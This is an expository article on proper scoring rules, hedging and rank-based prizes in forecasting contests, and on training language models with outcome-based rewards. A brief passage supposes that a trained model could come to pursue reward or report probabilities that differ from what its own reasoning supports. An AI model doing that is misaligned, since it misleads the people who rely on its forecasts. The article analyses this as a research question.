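# How Training on Aggregate Forecasting Rewards Affects Effort and Honesty on Individual Questions

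## Scoring one forecast, and rewarding many

Forecasting tournaments and researchers who train language models to forecast usually reward performance over many questions together. A tournament adds up each entrant's scores and gives prizes to the highest scorers. Training adjusts a model to raise its average score over thousands of past events. But the forecaster answers one question at a time, and a reward for the whole batch may not favour a truthful and careful answer to each question. Three bodies of work bear on when it does: the mathematics of scoring rules, which weather forecasters were already developing in 1950; studies of people in forecasting competitions; and experiments, mostly from 2025 and 2026, in which language models learn from the outcomes of real events.

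### Questions and outcomes

A forecasting question describes a future event precisely enough that people can later agree on whether it happened. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of whether official figures for March 2026 will show US consumer price inflation of 4.0% or more over the previous twelve months. The forecaster states a probability before a deadline. Afterwards, someone applies the written criteria and *resolves* the question as Yes or No.

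Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, doesn't score every question. Administrators can resolve a question as Ambiguous, when nobody can establish what happened, or Annulled, when events have overturned something the question took for granted, and neither kind counts toward a forecaster's score. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) put the platform's historical annulment rate at about 8%. They estimated a rate of about 4% for questions written by their own AI agents, and found that their automated resolver got about 5% of outcomes wrong.

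A bigger difficulty is that each question yields only one outcome. If a forecaster says 70% and the event doesn't happen, that proves very little, since three in ten such events should fail to happen. Bosse and colleagues point out that telling a good 70% forecast from a poor 60% one takes many questions. Even over 100 independent events that each have a 70% chance, the observed frequency has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, so the ten-point gap is only about two standard errors.

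### Two scoring rules, and why they favour honesty

The *belief* is the probability the forecaster holds, and the *report* is the probability it states. A report is honest if it equals the belief, whether or not the belief is accurate. A *scoring rule* is a formula that turns the report and the outcome into a number.

The most common scoring rule, the Brier score, comes from *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950). It is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A report of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Brier's original version added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2 and gave exactly double these numbers. Researchers still use that form for questions with several possible answers,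 which is why some published Brier scores look so high. When researchers use the score as a training reward, they flip its sign so that higher is better.

The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Higher log scores are better, and zero is perfect. A forecast of 0.7 scores −0.36 if the event happens and −1.20 if it does not. The log and Brier scores differ most for probabilities near 0% or 100%. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9%. This raises the log score by 0.009 if the event happens and lowers it by 2.3 if it doesn't. The same mistake raises the Brier penalty by less than 0.02, because the worst possible Brier score is 1.

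Some plausible scoring formulas don't favour honesty. Suppose a forecaster earns the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. Metaculus applies this rule to the question of whether a fair die will show a six. The honest forecast of about 17% earns 0.72 on average, while a forecast of 5% earns 0.80. A forecaster trying to maximise its score would therefore exaggerate its beliefs.

A *strictly proper* rule removes the temptation. In the definition that Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, use, a rule is strictly proper if the forecaster's expected score, worked out from its own belief, is highest when the report equals the belief and lower for every other report. The Brier score passes, and the proof is short. Call the belief $b$ and the report $r$. With probability $b$ the event happens and the loss is $(1-r)^2$; otherwise the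 loss is $r^2$. The expected loss is therefore

$$b(1-r)^2 + (1-b)r^2 = b(1-b) + (r-b)^2.$$

The first term does not depend on the forecaster's report. The second term is zero when $r=b$ and positive otherwise, so the scoring rule is strictly proper.

If a forecaster believes an event has a probability of 0.7, the expected loss is 0.21 for an honest report and 0.25 for a report of either 0.5 or 0.9. The 0.21 is unavoidable because the event is uncertain, and the extra 0.04 comes from the misreport. Small misreports add very little to the expected loss. Reporting 0.65 instead of 0.7 adds 0.0025, which a fairly weak competing motive could outweigh.

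The log score is strictly proper too, but its penalty depends on the direction of the error as well as its size. For the same belief of 0.7, reporting 0.5 lowers the expected log score by 0.08, and reporting 0.9 lowers it by 0.15.

All of this assumes that the forecaster wants only to maximize their expected score. The proof doesn't apply to someone who wants to finish first, or who would accept a lower average in exchange for more consistent scores.

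### Honesty, accuracy and calibration

Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished consistency from quality. Consistency is the match between a forecaster's judgment and the forecast, which is honesty. Quality is the match between the forecast and what then happened. It includes accuracy and calibration, which often occur together, but a forecaster can have one without the other. Accuracy is closeness to the outcomes, which the average Brier or log score measures. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies, so about 70% of the events to which a forecaster gives 70% should happen.

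A forecaster who sincerely thinks a fair coin is loaded, and says "90% heads" before every toss, is honest but badly calibrated. Heads comes up only half the time, so her average Brier score is 0.41, far worse than the 0.25 she would get by always saying 50%.

A forecaster can just as easily be calibrated without being honest. Suppose a weather forecaster correctly believes that the chance of rain is 60% on four days out of ten and 10% on the other six. Rain then falls on 30% of days. If he says "30%" every morning, he is perfectly calibrated in the long run, but his average Brier score is 0.21, which is worse than the 0.15 he would have got by saying what he believed. Brier made a similar comparison with ten actual rain forecasts. In his version of the score, which is double the one used here, the forecasts scored 0.19, and a constant 30% would have scored 0.42.

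A forecaster can score well on accuracy without being honest. Suppose an analyst correctly believes that each event has either a 98% or a 2% chance of happening, but reports 80% or 20% because she dislikes sounding sure. Her reports are dishonest, and they are miscalibrated because the events she gives an 80% chance happen 98% of the time. Yet her average Brier score is 0.052, much better than the honest weather forecaster's 0.15. Part of that advantage may come from easier questions. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations.

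Calibration is defined only for a batch of forecasts. The usual summary is *expected calibration error*, or ECE. Turtel and colleagues, for instance, sort reports into ten bins, find the gap in each bin between the average report and the observed frequency, and average those gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. The man who always says 30% puts all his reports in one bin, and the gap there shrinks toward zero as the days go by.

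Anyone with a record of forecasts and outcomes can compute accuracy and calibration. Honesty is harder to check because the record does not show what the forecaster believed.

### Kinds of aggregate reward

There are three main ways to turn a batch of answers into one reward. A *summed reward* adds or averages the scores for each question. A *rank reward* depends on placing above other forecasters. A *calibration reward* depends on how closely the probabilities forecast across the batch match how often the events happened.

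Different ways of rewarding many forecasts can treat the same forecasts very differently. Suppose the weather forecaster who always says 30% competes for 100 days against a colleague who has the same beliefs but reports them honestly. The honest colleague's expected total loss is 15 points, and the constant forecaster's is 21. If the reward is based on summed scores, the honest colleague expects to do six points better. If only first place wins a prize, the honest colleague gets it almost every time, and the constant forecaster gets nothing even when the totals are close. If the reward depends only on long-run calibration, both get the same.

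All three exist in practice, often mixed together. One Metaculus leaderboard ranks people by the sum of their scores across many questions. In its tournaments, according to the *Scores FAQ*, Metaculus adds up how far each entrant beat the other forecasters on each question, ranks people by that sum, and divides the prize money in proportion to the square of that sum (a negative sum earns nothing). *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) notes that people are seldom paid their scores outside experimental labs, and that most real settings are competitions with prizes for the highest places. The Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, gave its top 2% the title of "superforecaster" and a paid trip to a conference.

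### What the forecaster controls

In the proof above, the forecaster can adjust only its report. In practice, it also controls its *effort*, meaning the searching, reading and reasoning it does before it reports, and it may have some influence over which questions count. Brier raised the problem of effort in 1950, when he observed that it is often easier to work out how different forecasts would affect the score than to analyse the weather. He saw this as a reason why forecasters end up "playing the system".

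*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains a language model to search for news and then forecast, and gives a way to separate effort from reporting. It compares a forecaster's score with that of an ideal forecaster that has read everything available on the date of the forecast and draws the right conclusion from it. The difference between the two scores has two parts. The *information gap* is the score lost by not finding available evidence, and the *reporting gap* is the score lost by misstating what the evidence it did find supports.

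Suppose the evidence a forecaster has found supports 0.7, and one more article is equally likely to move the right answer up to 0.9 or down to 0.5. The forecaster skips the article and reports 0.6. Under the Brier score, the information gap is $0.2^2 = 0.04$ and the reporting gap is $0.1^2 = 0.01$, so the average loss relative to the ideal forecaster is 0.05. Reading the article would have reduced the average loss four times as much as fixing the report. The score doesn't include the effort of reading, so it can't show whether reading the article would have been worthwhile.

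A forecaster has a reporting gap if it sincerely misreads its evidence or if it reads the evidence correctly but states something else, so the gap does not measure dishonesty.

The effect of skipping a question depends on how blanks are scored. In a Metaculus tournament, an unanswered question adds zero to the sum, which is better than a negative score and worse than a positive one. A model in training normally has to answer the questions it gets, but it can fail to produce a usable number. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) gave such failures the worst possible Brier score, 1.0, during training. At test time they scored them 0.25, the same as an answer of 50%.

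### Training a language model on outcomes

The 2026 experiment by Turtel and colleagues shows the basic method well. They started with 8,041 yes-or-no questions about news events that had already resolved, kept 965 of them for testing, and trained an open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B, on the rest. Training on one question goes like this:

1. The model reads the question together with information from before a cutoff date, so that it faces the event as a forecaster at the time would have.
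2. It writes out some reasoning and ends with a probability. It does this eight times, and because the sampling is partly random the eight attempts differ.
3. A scoring rule compares each of the eight probabilities with the known outcome.
4. The training algorithm subtracts the average of the eight scores from each score. It then adjusts the model's weights so that the attempts above average become more likely and those below average less likely.

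Training does not grade the reasoning, which changes only because some lines of reasoning tend to come before better forecasts. The method is a variant of *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO). It leaves out reward standardisation, a step in standard GRPO that divides by the spread of the scores and can distort the probabilities a model learns to give.

Suppose the model makes only four attempts and the reward is the negative Brier score. The table shows each attempt's score minus the group average. This difference determines whether training makes the attempt more or less likely, and how strongly.

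| Report | If the event happens | If it does not | Average when the true chance is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.1225 | +0.2275 | −0.0175 |
| 0.6 | −0.0325 | +0.1175 | +0.0125 |
| 0.7 | +0.0375 | −0.0125 | +0.0225 |
| 0.9 | +0.1175 | −0.3325 | −0.0175 |

On any single question, the biggest upward push goes to the highest report, 0.9, if the event happens and to the lowest, 0.5, if it doesn't. The report of 0.7 gets the biggest push only in the last column, which averages over many events of the same kind. Strict properness therefore affects training through the average of many noisy pushes. Using fresh events also matters. In the 2025 experiment, Turtel and colleagues showed the model each question only once, because on a second pass it began to learn the outcomes themselves.

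The method does improve forecasts. On held-out questions in Turtel and colleagues' 2026 experiment, training with the Brier reward cut the average Brier score from 0.186 to 0.165 and the ECE from 0.110 to 0.057. Training with the log reward gave almost the same Brier score and a lower ECE, 0.043. They tried five strictly proper rewards in all, and the resulting models differed in calibration and in how they used the probability scale. Most of the rewards had only one training run, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Still, rewards with the same optimal report need not produce the same forecaster after a finite amount of training.

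Ye and colleagues extend the same idea to effort. Their model chooses its own search queries and decides which articles to read. The score for its final probability reinforces or discourages the whole sequence, so training can also teach the model to search well.

Training a model with a scoring rule differs from paying a person according to one. The person learns the rule, thinks about which report will earn the most, and chooses it because she wants the money. If she doesn't care about the money, the rule won't affect her report. In training, the algorithm changes the model after each batch of attempts, so the model's reports can drift toward those that scored well even if it doesn't want the reward or know that there is one. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* makes the general case, using the example of an agent that gets a reward for picking up trash. It argues that the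 reward strengthens the agent's routines for recognising trash and going after it, but doesn't lead the agent to value the reward itself.

Others disagree about where this leads. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* reports that some people expect powerful AI systems to end up pursuing reward for its own sake. It adds that the rival predictions share the premise that training favours behaviour that scores well, whatever the motive.

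That premise is enough for most questions about forecasting rewards. The calculation with 0.21 and 0.25 identifies both the report that a score-seeking person would choose and the report that training reinforces most on average. It is less useful for judging honesty. If a model used to say 0.9 on a certain kind of question and says 0.7 after training, it may have learned to judge the evidence better, or it may have learned to report lower numbers while its reasoning still points to 0.9, and the score would be the same in either case.

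## When a summed score keeps each answer honest, and when it invites hedging

A strictly proper scoring rule makes an honest report the best one on a single question. Honesty remains best on each question when the scores from many questions are added up, as long as four premises hold.

Suppose a forecaster answers $n$ questions. On question $i$ it holds belief $b_i$, gives report $r_i$, and receives the score $S(r_i,x_i)$ once the outcome $x_i$ is in. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the expected total is

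$$E[S(r_1,x_1)] + E[S(r_2,x_2)] + \dots + E[S(r_n,x_n)].$$

Each report appears in only one term of the sum, so the forecaster can choose each report separately, and strict properness makes its belief the best choice. With the Brier score, misreporting worsens the expected total by the sum of the terms $(r_i-b_i)^2$. None of these is negative, so a misreport on one question can't make up for a loss on another. This holds even when the events are related, because correlation changes how much the total varies but not its average.

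The argument needs all of the following:

1. The reward is additive, meaning that it is a sum or average of separate scores. *Rewards for finishing first* and *Rewards for calibration over a batch of questions* drop this premise.
2. The forecaster cares only about the expected total. A forecaster with a taste or distaste for risk does not, and the rest of this section is about such forecasters.
3. The set of questions is fixed. *Choosing which questions count* drops this premise.
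4. No report affects the outcome of another question (or of its own). *Rare, unresolved and linked questions* drops this one.

### A forecaster who dislikes risk

Suppose each question is scored as 1 minus the squared error, so scores run from 0 to 1 and higher is better. Suppose also that the forecaster values the square root of its total score. Going from 0 to 25 points is then worth as much to it as going from 25 to 100, so it will accept a somewhat lower expected total if the total varies less.

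On a single question, a forecaster that believes an event has a probability of 0.7 and reports 0.7 scores 0.91 if the event happens and 0.51 if it doesn't. If it reports 0.65 instead, it scores 0.8775 or 0.5775. This shrinks the gap between the two outcomes from 0.40 to 0.30 but lowers the average score only from 0.79 to 0.7875. If the forecaster maximizes the expected square root of its score, its best report is about 0.65, which raises that expectation from 0.8820 to 0.8837.

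*Hedging* means moving a report away from the belief in this way, to make the total reward less variable. A small misreport lowers the expected reward in proportion to the square of its size, but it narrows the gap between the rewards for the two outcomes in direct proportion to its size. A very small shift toward 50% therefore reduces risk while barely lowering the expected reward. So any forecaster who dislikes risk will hedge at least a little, unless its belief is exactly 0%, 50% or 100%. Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, prove this for every strictly proper rule under which a report of 50% earns the same reward whether or not the event happens, which includes the Brier and log scores. They also show that more risk-averse forecasters hedge more.

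Suppose the same forecaster answers 100 questions, with a belief of 0.7 on each. If they all depend on the same event, honest reports earn a total of either 91 or 51. Every possible total is 100 times what it was with one question, and its square root is 10 times as large, so the ranking of possible reports doesn't change and the best report is still about 0.65.

If the 100 events are independent, good and bad luck mostly cancel. Honest reports still total 79 on average, but the standard deviation is about 1.8 points, compared with 18 when a single event decides every question. This leaves little risk to hedge, and the best report is 0.6995.

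That return to honesty depends partly on the square root. Losing a point matters less to a forecaster that values the square root of its total when it already has many points. Other forecasters may dislike a given gamble just as much however many points they have. For example, this is true of a forecaster that values a total of $T$ at $-e^{-0.76T}$. I chose the constant 0.76 so that this forecaster also reports 0.65 on a single question.

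| Questions, each with a belief of 0.7 | Best report if the forecaster values the square root of the total | Best report if it dislikes a given gamble equally at every total |
|---|---|---|
| One question | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 100 questions on one event | 0.65 | 0.505 |
| 100 independent questions | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The forecaster in the last column treats each independent question as if it were the only one, so adding more doesn't make it more honest. (It would if the reward were the average score instead of the sum, because each of a hundred questions would then carry a hundredth of the risk.) A hundred questions on one event push its forecast almost to 50%. The two forecasters differ a lot, but correlation between questions matters more than their number for both, since adding independent questions never increases the hedging and adding questions about the same event never reduces it.

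Real sets of questions fall in between. If 100 questions depend on ten independent events, with ten questions on each, the square-root forecaster reports about 0.695, exactly as it would with ten independent questions. If every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.1, the hedging also stays at roughly the level for ten independent questions, however many questions there are.

The risk in a summed score depends on how the scores are correlated, which isn't always how the events are correlated. Suppose a forecaster gives one candidate a 70% chance of winning an election and her only rival 30%. The two events can't both happen, but both forecasts score well if the first candidate wins and badly if she loses, so the second question adds risk.

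A forecaster that gains from variance does the reverse and overstates its confidence. If it values the square of its total score, its best report on a single question is 0.8 when its belief is 0.6, and 1 when its belief is 0.7. These best reports are the same for 100 questions on the same event. With 100 independent questions and a belief of 0.7 on each, the best report is only 0.701. Few people value the square of their score, but a prize for first place can also reward variance.

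### Hedging between a game and a forecast

Economists ran into this problem because they often pay people in experiments both for how they play a game and for predicting how others will play. The total is then a sum of two rewards that depend on the same events. Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2010), in *Belief elicitation in experiments*, tested whether people use one reward to hedge against the other. They ran nine versions of two games with 282 students in London and Copenhagen. In each game they compared students paid for both tasks with students paid for only one task, chosen at random at the end. When only one task pays, a good result in one can't make up for a bad result in the other.

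In the London game, a student could take a safe payoff of 10 or trust a partner, which paid 14 if the partner cooperated and 7 if not. Each student also guessed how many of the nine others in the room would cooperate, and earned up to 15 under a squared-error rule. A student could hedge by trusting her partner and making a pessimistic guess, but nobody seems to have done so. Of the 30 students paid for both tasks, 16 trusted their partners, compared with 17 of the 30 paid for only one. The average guess among those who trusted was 6.13 in the first group and 6.18 in the second.

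That is weak evidence that people don't hedge, because the gain from hedging was small. At typical levels of risk aversion, only students whose beliefs fell in a narrow range would have benefited. In a questionnaire afterwards, 17 of the 60 students said they had reduced their risk in a simpler way, by making their guess less extreme than what they believed. Blanco and colleagues don't count this as hedging, since they use the word only for insuring one task against another, but it is equivalent to reporting 0.65 with a belief of 0.7.

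The Copenhagen game made the opportunity to hedge much more obvious. Two players each chose X or Y. If their choices differed, one earned 16 and the other 14, and if they matched, both earned nothing. Each player also guessed the other's choice and stated her confidence, for up to 15 more. A player who chose X and confidently guessed that the other would also choose X was certain to earn at least 15, because either the game or the guess had to pay.

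Of the 40 students paid for both tasks, 13 (33%) combined a choice and a fully confident guess in this way, compared with 12 (16%) of the 74 paid for one. The difference is only borderline significant, but the questionnaires give clearer evidence that hedging was the reason. Fifteen of the 40 explained the hedging opportunity in their own words, and 11 of those had used it. Only two of the 74 explained it, and neither had made the hedging choice.

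Some students noticed that they could hedge but chose not to. A few said they would rather take the risk. Others expected most people to hedge by choosing X, so they chose Y and guessed X in the hope of winning both payments. The chance to hedge changed their answers even though they didn't hedge.

We can't use the Copenhagen experiment to measure how far hedging moves a probability under the Brier score, because its payment for guesses wasn't strictly proper and rewarded a risk-neutral player for always claiming full confidence. Blanco and colleagues chose it partly to make hedging easier to detect. The two games suggest that people hedge only when they notice the opportunity. In a 2008 version of the paper, which had the London game but not the Copenhagen one, Blanco and colleagues had concluded that hedging wasn't a serious concern.

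In another version of the Copenhagen game, players could also make a safe guess, and hedging between the tasks almost disappeared. Many took the safe guess, though hedging would have served them better. The Brier score always offers a safe answer, since a report of 50% earns the same score whatever happens. Forecasters who want less risk may move toward 50% instead of working out which of their questions could hedge the others.

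### Larger payments, outside stakes and bets

Armantier and Treich studied forecasts directly by asking 301 current and former university students in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, about rolls of two ten-sided dice, for which the true probabilities were easy to check. Each student answered 30 questions by picking rows from a table. Each row listed one payment if the event happened and another if it didn't, both set by a Brier-type rule. At the end, one randomly drawn question determined the student's pay.

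In the control group, students could earn at most 4,000 CFA francs, about $9. Their reports leaned toward 50%, as the theory predicts for people who dislike risk. Armantier and Treich estimated that on the simplest questions, a 10-point rise in the true probability near the middle of the range raised the report by about 7 points. In another group, they multiplied every payment by ten, which made the top prize slightly more than a graduate's average monthly starting salary. The same rise moved that group's reports by only 3 points.

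A forecaster who values the square root of its winnings would not have reacted to the larger payments, but these students did. In that respect they were closer to the forecaster in the last column of the table above. Paying ten times as much for one question creates the same gamble as asking ten questions about one event. If tournament forecasters are like these students, they could hedge more on a group of questions about the same election than the square-root example suggests.

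A third group received a flat fee and only imagined being paid for accuracy. Their reports rose by 9 points for each 10-point rise in the true probability, but were noisier. People took less care when accuracy didn't affect their pay, although paying more for accuracy also made their reports less honest.

Two groups had an outside stake, a bonus paid if the event happened. A risk-averse student with such a bonus should lower her report, because she is already better off if the event happens and a lower report pays more if it doesn't. The students did lower their reports on likely events, but by less than predicted. With a bonus of 2,000 francs, reports should in theory be too high for events with a true probability below 25% and too low for those above it. The actual crossing point was about 43%. With a bonus of 8,000 francs, reports should have been too low at every probability, but the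 crossing point only fell to about 39%.

The remaining two groups could bet up to 2,000 francs on each event. In theory, if the bet is double-or-nothing, a risk-averse student who bets some of her money but not all of it should report exactly 50%, whatever she believes. This is because the bet and the report both move money from one outcome to the other, and she does best to use whichever gains more per franc risked. Raising a report slightly from $q$ gains $(1-q)/q$ francs if the event happens for every franc it loses if the event doesn't, while the bet gains one franc for every franc risked. Raising the report therefore gains more than the bet when the report is below 50%, and less when it is above. If a winning bet returns four times the amount, she should report exactly 25%.

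The students did not come close to this. Their reports still rose with the true probability, though less steeply than in the control group. They tended to bet heavily on likely events and report lower probabilities for them, using the forecast as partial insurance against losing the bet.

Not all the shading in these experiments was hedging. When Armantier and Treich described events with the same probabilities in a more complicated way, for example through the sum of the two dice, reports moved closer to 50% even though the pay was the same. Some students may have reported their beliefs honestly but been unable to work out the odds. The comparison between ordinary and tenfold pay is better evidence of hedging, because both groups answered the same questions.

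Outside stakes are hard to rule out. A forecaster who owns shares in an airline has a stake in a question about oil prices, and the organiser of a tournament usually won't know about the shares. Armantier and Treich point out that such stakes are often much larger than the reward for the forecast.

### Paying for one question, or in lottery tickets

Blanco and colleagues recommend the method they used for comparison, which is to draw one task at random and pay only for that. With $n$ forecasting questions, and $u$ for the value the forecaster places on its pay, the expected value becomes

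$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(E[u(S(r_1,x_1))] + \dots + E[u(S(r_n,x_n))]\Big).$$

With random payment, each report again has its own term, so correlation between the questions no longer matters. But each term now contains $u$, and the forecaster still wants to reduce the risk on whichever question is drawn. The square-root forecaster reports 0.65 on every question. That is no better than under a summed reward if the questions all depend on one event, and it is worse if they are independent, because a summed reward would have brought the report to almost 0.70. Random payment stops the forecaster from using one question to hedge another, but it also stops good and bad luck from cancelling out across questions. Armantier and Treich paid for one question in 30, and their students still moved their reports toward 50%.

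The method also assumes that people consider each possible draw separately and weigh it by its probability, which some of Blanco and colleagues' students didn't do. In Copenhagen, four students who were paid for only one task hedged although they seemed to understand the rules, and six did the same in other versions of the game. They explained that they wanted to be right in exactly one task, which gave them a 50% chance of being paid whatever the other player did. They could have had a better chance by relying on their own guess about the other player, but they didn't trust it enough. Blanco and colleagues suggest that this was *ambiguity aversion*, a preference for known odds over unknown ones.

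Paying forecasters in lottery tickets addresses risk aversion. The score determines the forecaster's chance of winning a fixed prize, rather than an amount of money. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance of happening, and reports 0.7, has a 91% chance of the prize if it happens and a 51% chance if it doesn't, or 79% overall. Reporting 0.65 lowers the overall chance to 78.75%. Because the only outcomes are winning and not winning, even a risk-averse forecaster does best by maximising the chance of winning. *Eliciting beliefs by paying in chance* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) presents this as a general way to elicit honest opinions from people whose attitude to risk is unknown.

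It also works for many questions. If the chance of winning is the average score, the additivity argument applies again, and honesty is best on every question, however closely related they are. The score must have a lower and an upper limit, so the log score works only if the organiser restricts the reports. The prize must be worth the same to the forecaster whichever events happen. Armantier and Treich note that any outside stakes would also have to pay in lottery tickets, which an organiser cannot arrange for a forecaster's shares.

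The forecaster must also treat a chance of a chance as a single overall probability, and there is reason to doubt that people do. In one set of questions, Armantier and Treich used a coin toss to decide which of two dice events would count. Students shaded their reports on these questions more than their reports on simple events with the same overall probability. Armantier and Treich also mention earlier doubts about whether lottery tickets control for attitudes to risk in practice.

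Researchers can also leave the payments alone and correct the reports afterwards. *A truth serum for non-Bayesians*, by Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues, extends scoring rules to people who don't simply maximise their expected winnings. In the practical version, people first report probabilities for events whose odds are known. If someone reports 65% when the odds are 70%, the researcher can later read her 65% as 70%. But Armantier and Treich's students would have needed different corrections for simple and complicated odds, and it isn't obvious which correction suits a question about an election.

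### Do trained models hedge?

People's attitudes to risk can lead them to prefer a steady total, but standard training gives a language model no comparable reason to do so. The method that Turtel and colleagues used favours, on average, reports with a higher expected score, and it neither takes the square root of the total nor penalises its variance. The same would be true if a model answered 100 questions in one attempt and its reward was the sum of the scores.

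Correlated questions can still distort the model's reports. Suppose a training set contains 100 questions that depend on one election, and the favourite had a 70% chance. If she won, all 100 push the model's reports up, and if she lost, they all push them down. Averaged over the possible results, training still favours reporting 70%, but the model trains only on the result that occurred, so it may learn to be too confident in favourites or not confident enough. This error comes from having too few independent events, and it moves reports toward whatever happened, whereas hedging would move them toward 50%.

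A developer could accidentally build an attitude to risk into the training reward. If the reward were the square root of each question's score, it would no longer be strictly proper, and the best report for a belief of 0.7 would be about 0.65. Having many independent questions would not correct this, just as it doesn't when a random draw picks one question for payment.

If a trained model forecasts 65% when its evidence supports 70%, the reward may not have been strictly proper, the model may have misjudged the evidence, or it may have learned to state probabilities cautiously before the forecasting training began. Ordinary hedging is not the obvious explanation. A model could come to want reward and dislike risk, as a person might, but training would then discourage its hedging, because hedging lowers the expected score. For small shifts, that correction is weak compared with the noise from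 single outcomes, so a habit of slightly shading forecasts, whatever its cause, might survive a lot of training.

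## Rewards for finishing first

The additivity argument fails when a prize goes to the highest total, even if a strictly proper rule scores every question. The chance of winning depends on how a forecaster's whole set of answers compares with everyone else's, so it isn't a sum with one term per question. The answers with the highest expected total may not be the most likely to win.

Witkowski and colleagues give the simplest case, in which two forecasters predict one event and the one with the better score wins a prize. The first believes the event has an 80% chance of happening, and the second believes and reports 90%. If the first honestly reports 80%, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, so by her own estimate she has a 20% chance of winning. If she reports anything above 90%, she wins whenever the event happens, so her chance is 80%. Reporting 91% therefore quadruples her chance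 of winning, while worsening her expected Brier score only from 0.160 to 0.172.

She would rarely know her rival's report so exactly, but she can still gain by misreporting when she doesn't. Suppose the rival's report is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%, and is independent of the event. If she reports $r$ and the event happens, she wins when the rival's report is below $r$, which has probability $r$. If it doesn't happen, she wins with probability $1-r$. Her chance of winning is therefore the probability she reported for the actual outcome. This is the improper rule from the die example, and it makes 100% the best report for any event she thinks more likely than not.

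Most people care about their score as well as their rank. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modelled forecasters who want both, and found that a competitive forecaster should typically exaggerate toward 0% or 100%. The rival with the unpredictable report shows how the two motives combine. If the forecaster has belief $b$, puts weight $w$ on winning and puts the rest on her Brier score, her best report is

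$$r = b + \frac{w}{1-w}\cdot\frac{2b-1}{2},$$

or 0 or 1 if the formula goes past them. With a belief of 0.7, she reports 0.75 if winning has a fifth of the weight, 0.9 if it has half, and 1 if it has three fifths or more.

Lichtendahl and Winkler point out that this can make a well-calibrated forecaster look overconfident. They also show that a decision maker can correct for it. If he knows that the forecaster puts half the weight on winning, he can read her 0.9 as 0.7. But if she puts three fifths of the weight on winning, she reports 1 for every belief from 0.7 upward, and nobody can tell from the report which of those beliefs she holds.

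### Leaders, stragglers and long contests

Real contests usually ask many questions, but this does not guarantee that honesty is the best policy. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* for the standard format, which they call Simple Max and which gives the prize to the highest total score. They call the common view that honesty becomes the best policy as the number of questions grows "folklore", and quote a remark by Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, that "in the long run" it is best to be honest. Aldous was talking about the expected score, for which the remark is true.

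Their counterexample is a forecaster who is far ahead of her only rival. She predicts 20 independent events and knows the likelier outcome of each, with an 80% chance of being right. Her rival knows nothing and reports 50% throughout. If she honestly reports 80%, she beats him when she is right on at least 14 events and ties at 13. If she reports 65%, halfway between her belief and his, she needs only 12 to win. Reporting 65% worsens her expected Brier score per question from 0.160 to 0.1825 but raises her chance of winning from 94% to 99%.

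This is hedging, but she doesn't have to dislike risk to do it. Her lead is so large that she can lose the prize only through an unusual run of bad luck, and cautious reports make such a run less damaging. Monroe and colleagues compare her to a basketball team that runs down the clock when it is ahead.

The theorem covers contests with 21 or more questions, if the leader's advantage is big enough. When everyone else reports almost honestly, the leader never does worse by moving halfway toward their reports than by reporting almost honestly, and sometimes does better. An equilibrium is a set of strategies that are all best replies to one another, so the contest has no equilibrium in which everyone is nearly honest.

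With 100 questions instead of 20, the leader in the example wins more than 99.9% of the time by reporting honestly, so she can gain almost nothing by hedging. The report that maximizes her chance of winning is still far from her belief, but even a slight concern for accuracy would bring her report back to what she believes.

A forecaster who is behind can sometimes gain by gambling. Suppose there is only one event, with an 80% chance, and the leader reports 100%. A rival who sticks to 50% wins 20% of the time. If he picks 0% or 100% at random, he wins 35% of the time, counting each tie as half a win. Monroe and colleagues haven't found a version of this gambling that helps in long contests, and they conjecture that none exists when the number of questions is very large.

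They also prove that two forecasters will report nearly honestly if each thinks they have a reasonable chance of winning. When the outcome is that uncertain, each extra point adds roughly the same amount to the chance of winning, so maximising that chance is nearly the same as maximising the expected score. The remaining distortion shrinks as questions are added, but only while the contest stays close. If one forecaster is slightly better, they will build a clear lead in a long enough contest.

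The proof doesn't extend to contests with many forecasters. Monroe and colleagues expect that when several good forecasters compete, each will still want to exaggerate, because each has to beat the best of the others' scores, which is likely to include some good luck.

### Contestants who played to win

Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, runs an annual contest on the US college basketball tournament. Entrants give a win probability for every possible pairing of teams. Andrew Landgraf won in 2017, beating more than 440 competitors, according to *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket*, an article by Battelle, the research organisation where he worked.

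Landgraf built one model of the games and another of what his competitors would submit. He then simulated the contest 10,000 times to find the entry most likely to finish in the top five, the places that won prizes. In an interview reproduced in the blog post *wisdom of week 20* (2017), he put his chance of a top-five finish at 15% with his honest estimates and 25% with his optimised submission. The 25% figure is for two entries, which the rules allowed, so some of the gain may have come from the second entry.

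Other contestants gave similar advice. Arfa (2015), whose team came 79th out of 341 in an earlier year, told an audience to "gamble more" by changing the predictions for a few games by hand, and said that most of the top and bottom teams had done so. In *To Gamble or Not to Gamble in Kaggle's March Madness Competition*, another entrant, adamwlev, explained that predictions close to the average entry hurt the chance of a prize even when they match the true odds. He liked the two-entry rule because it let contestants submit one honest forecast and one gamble.

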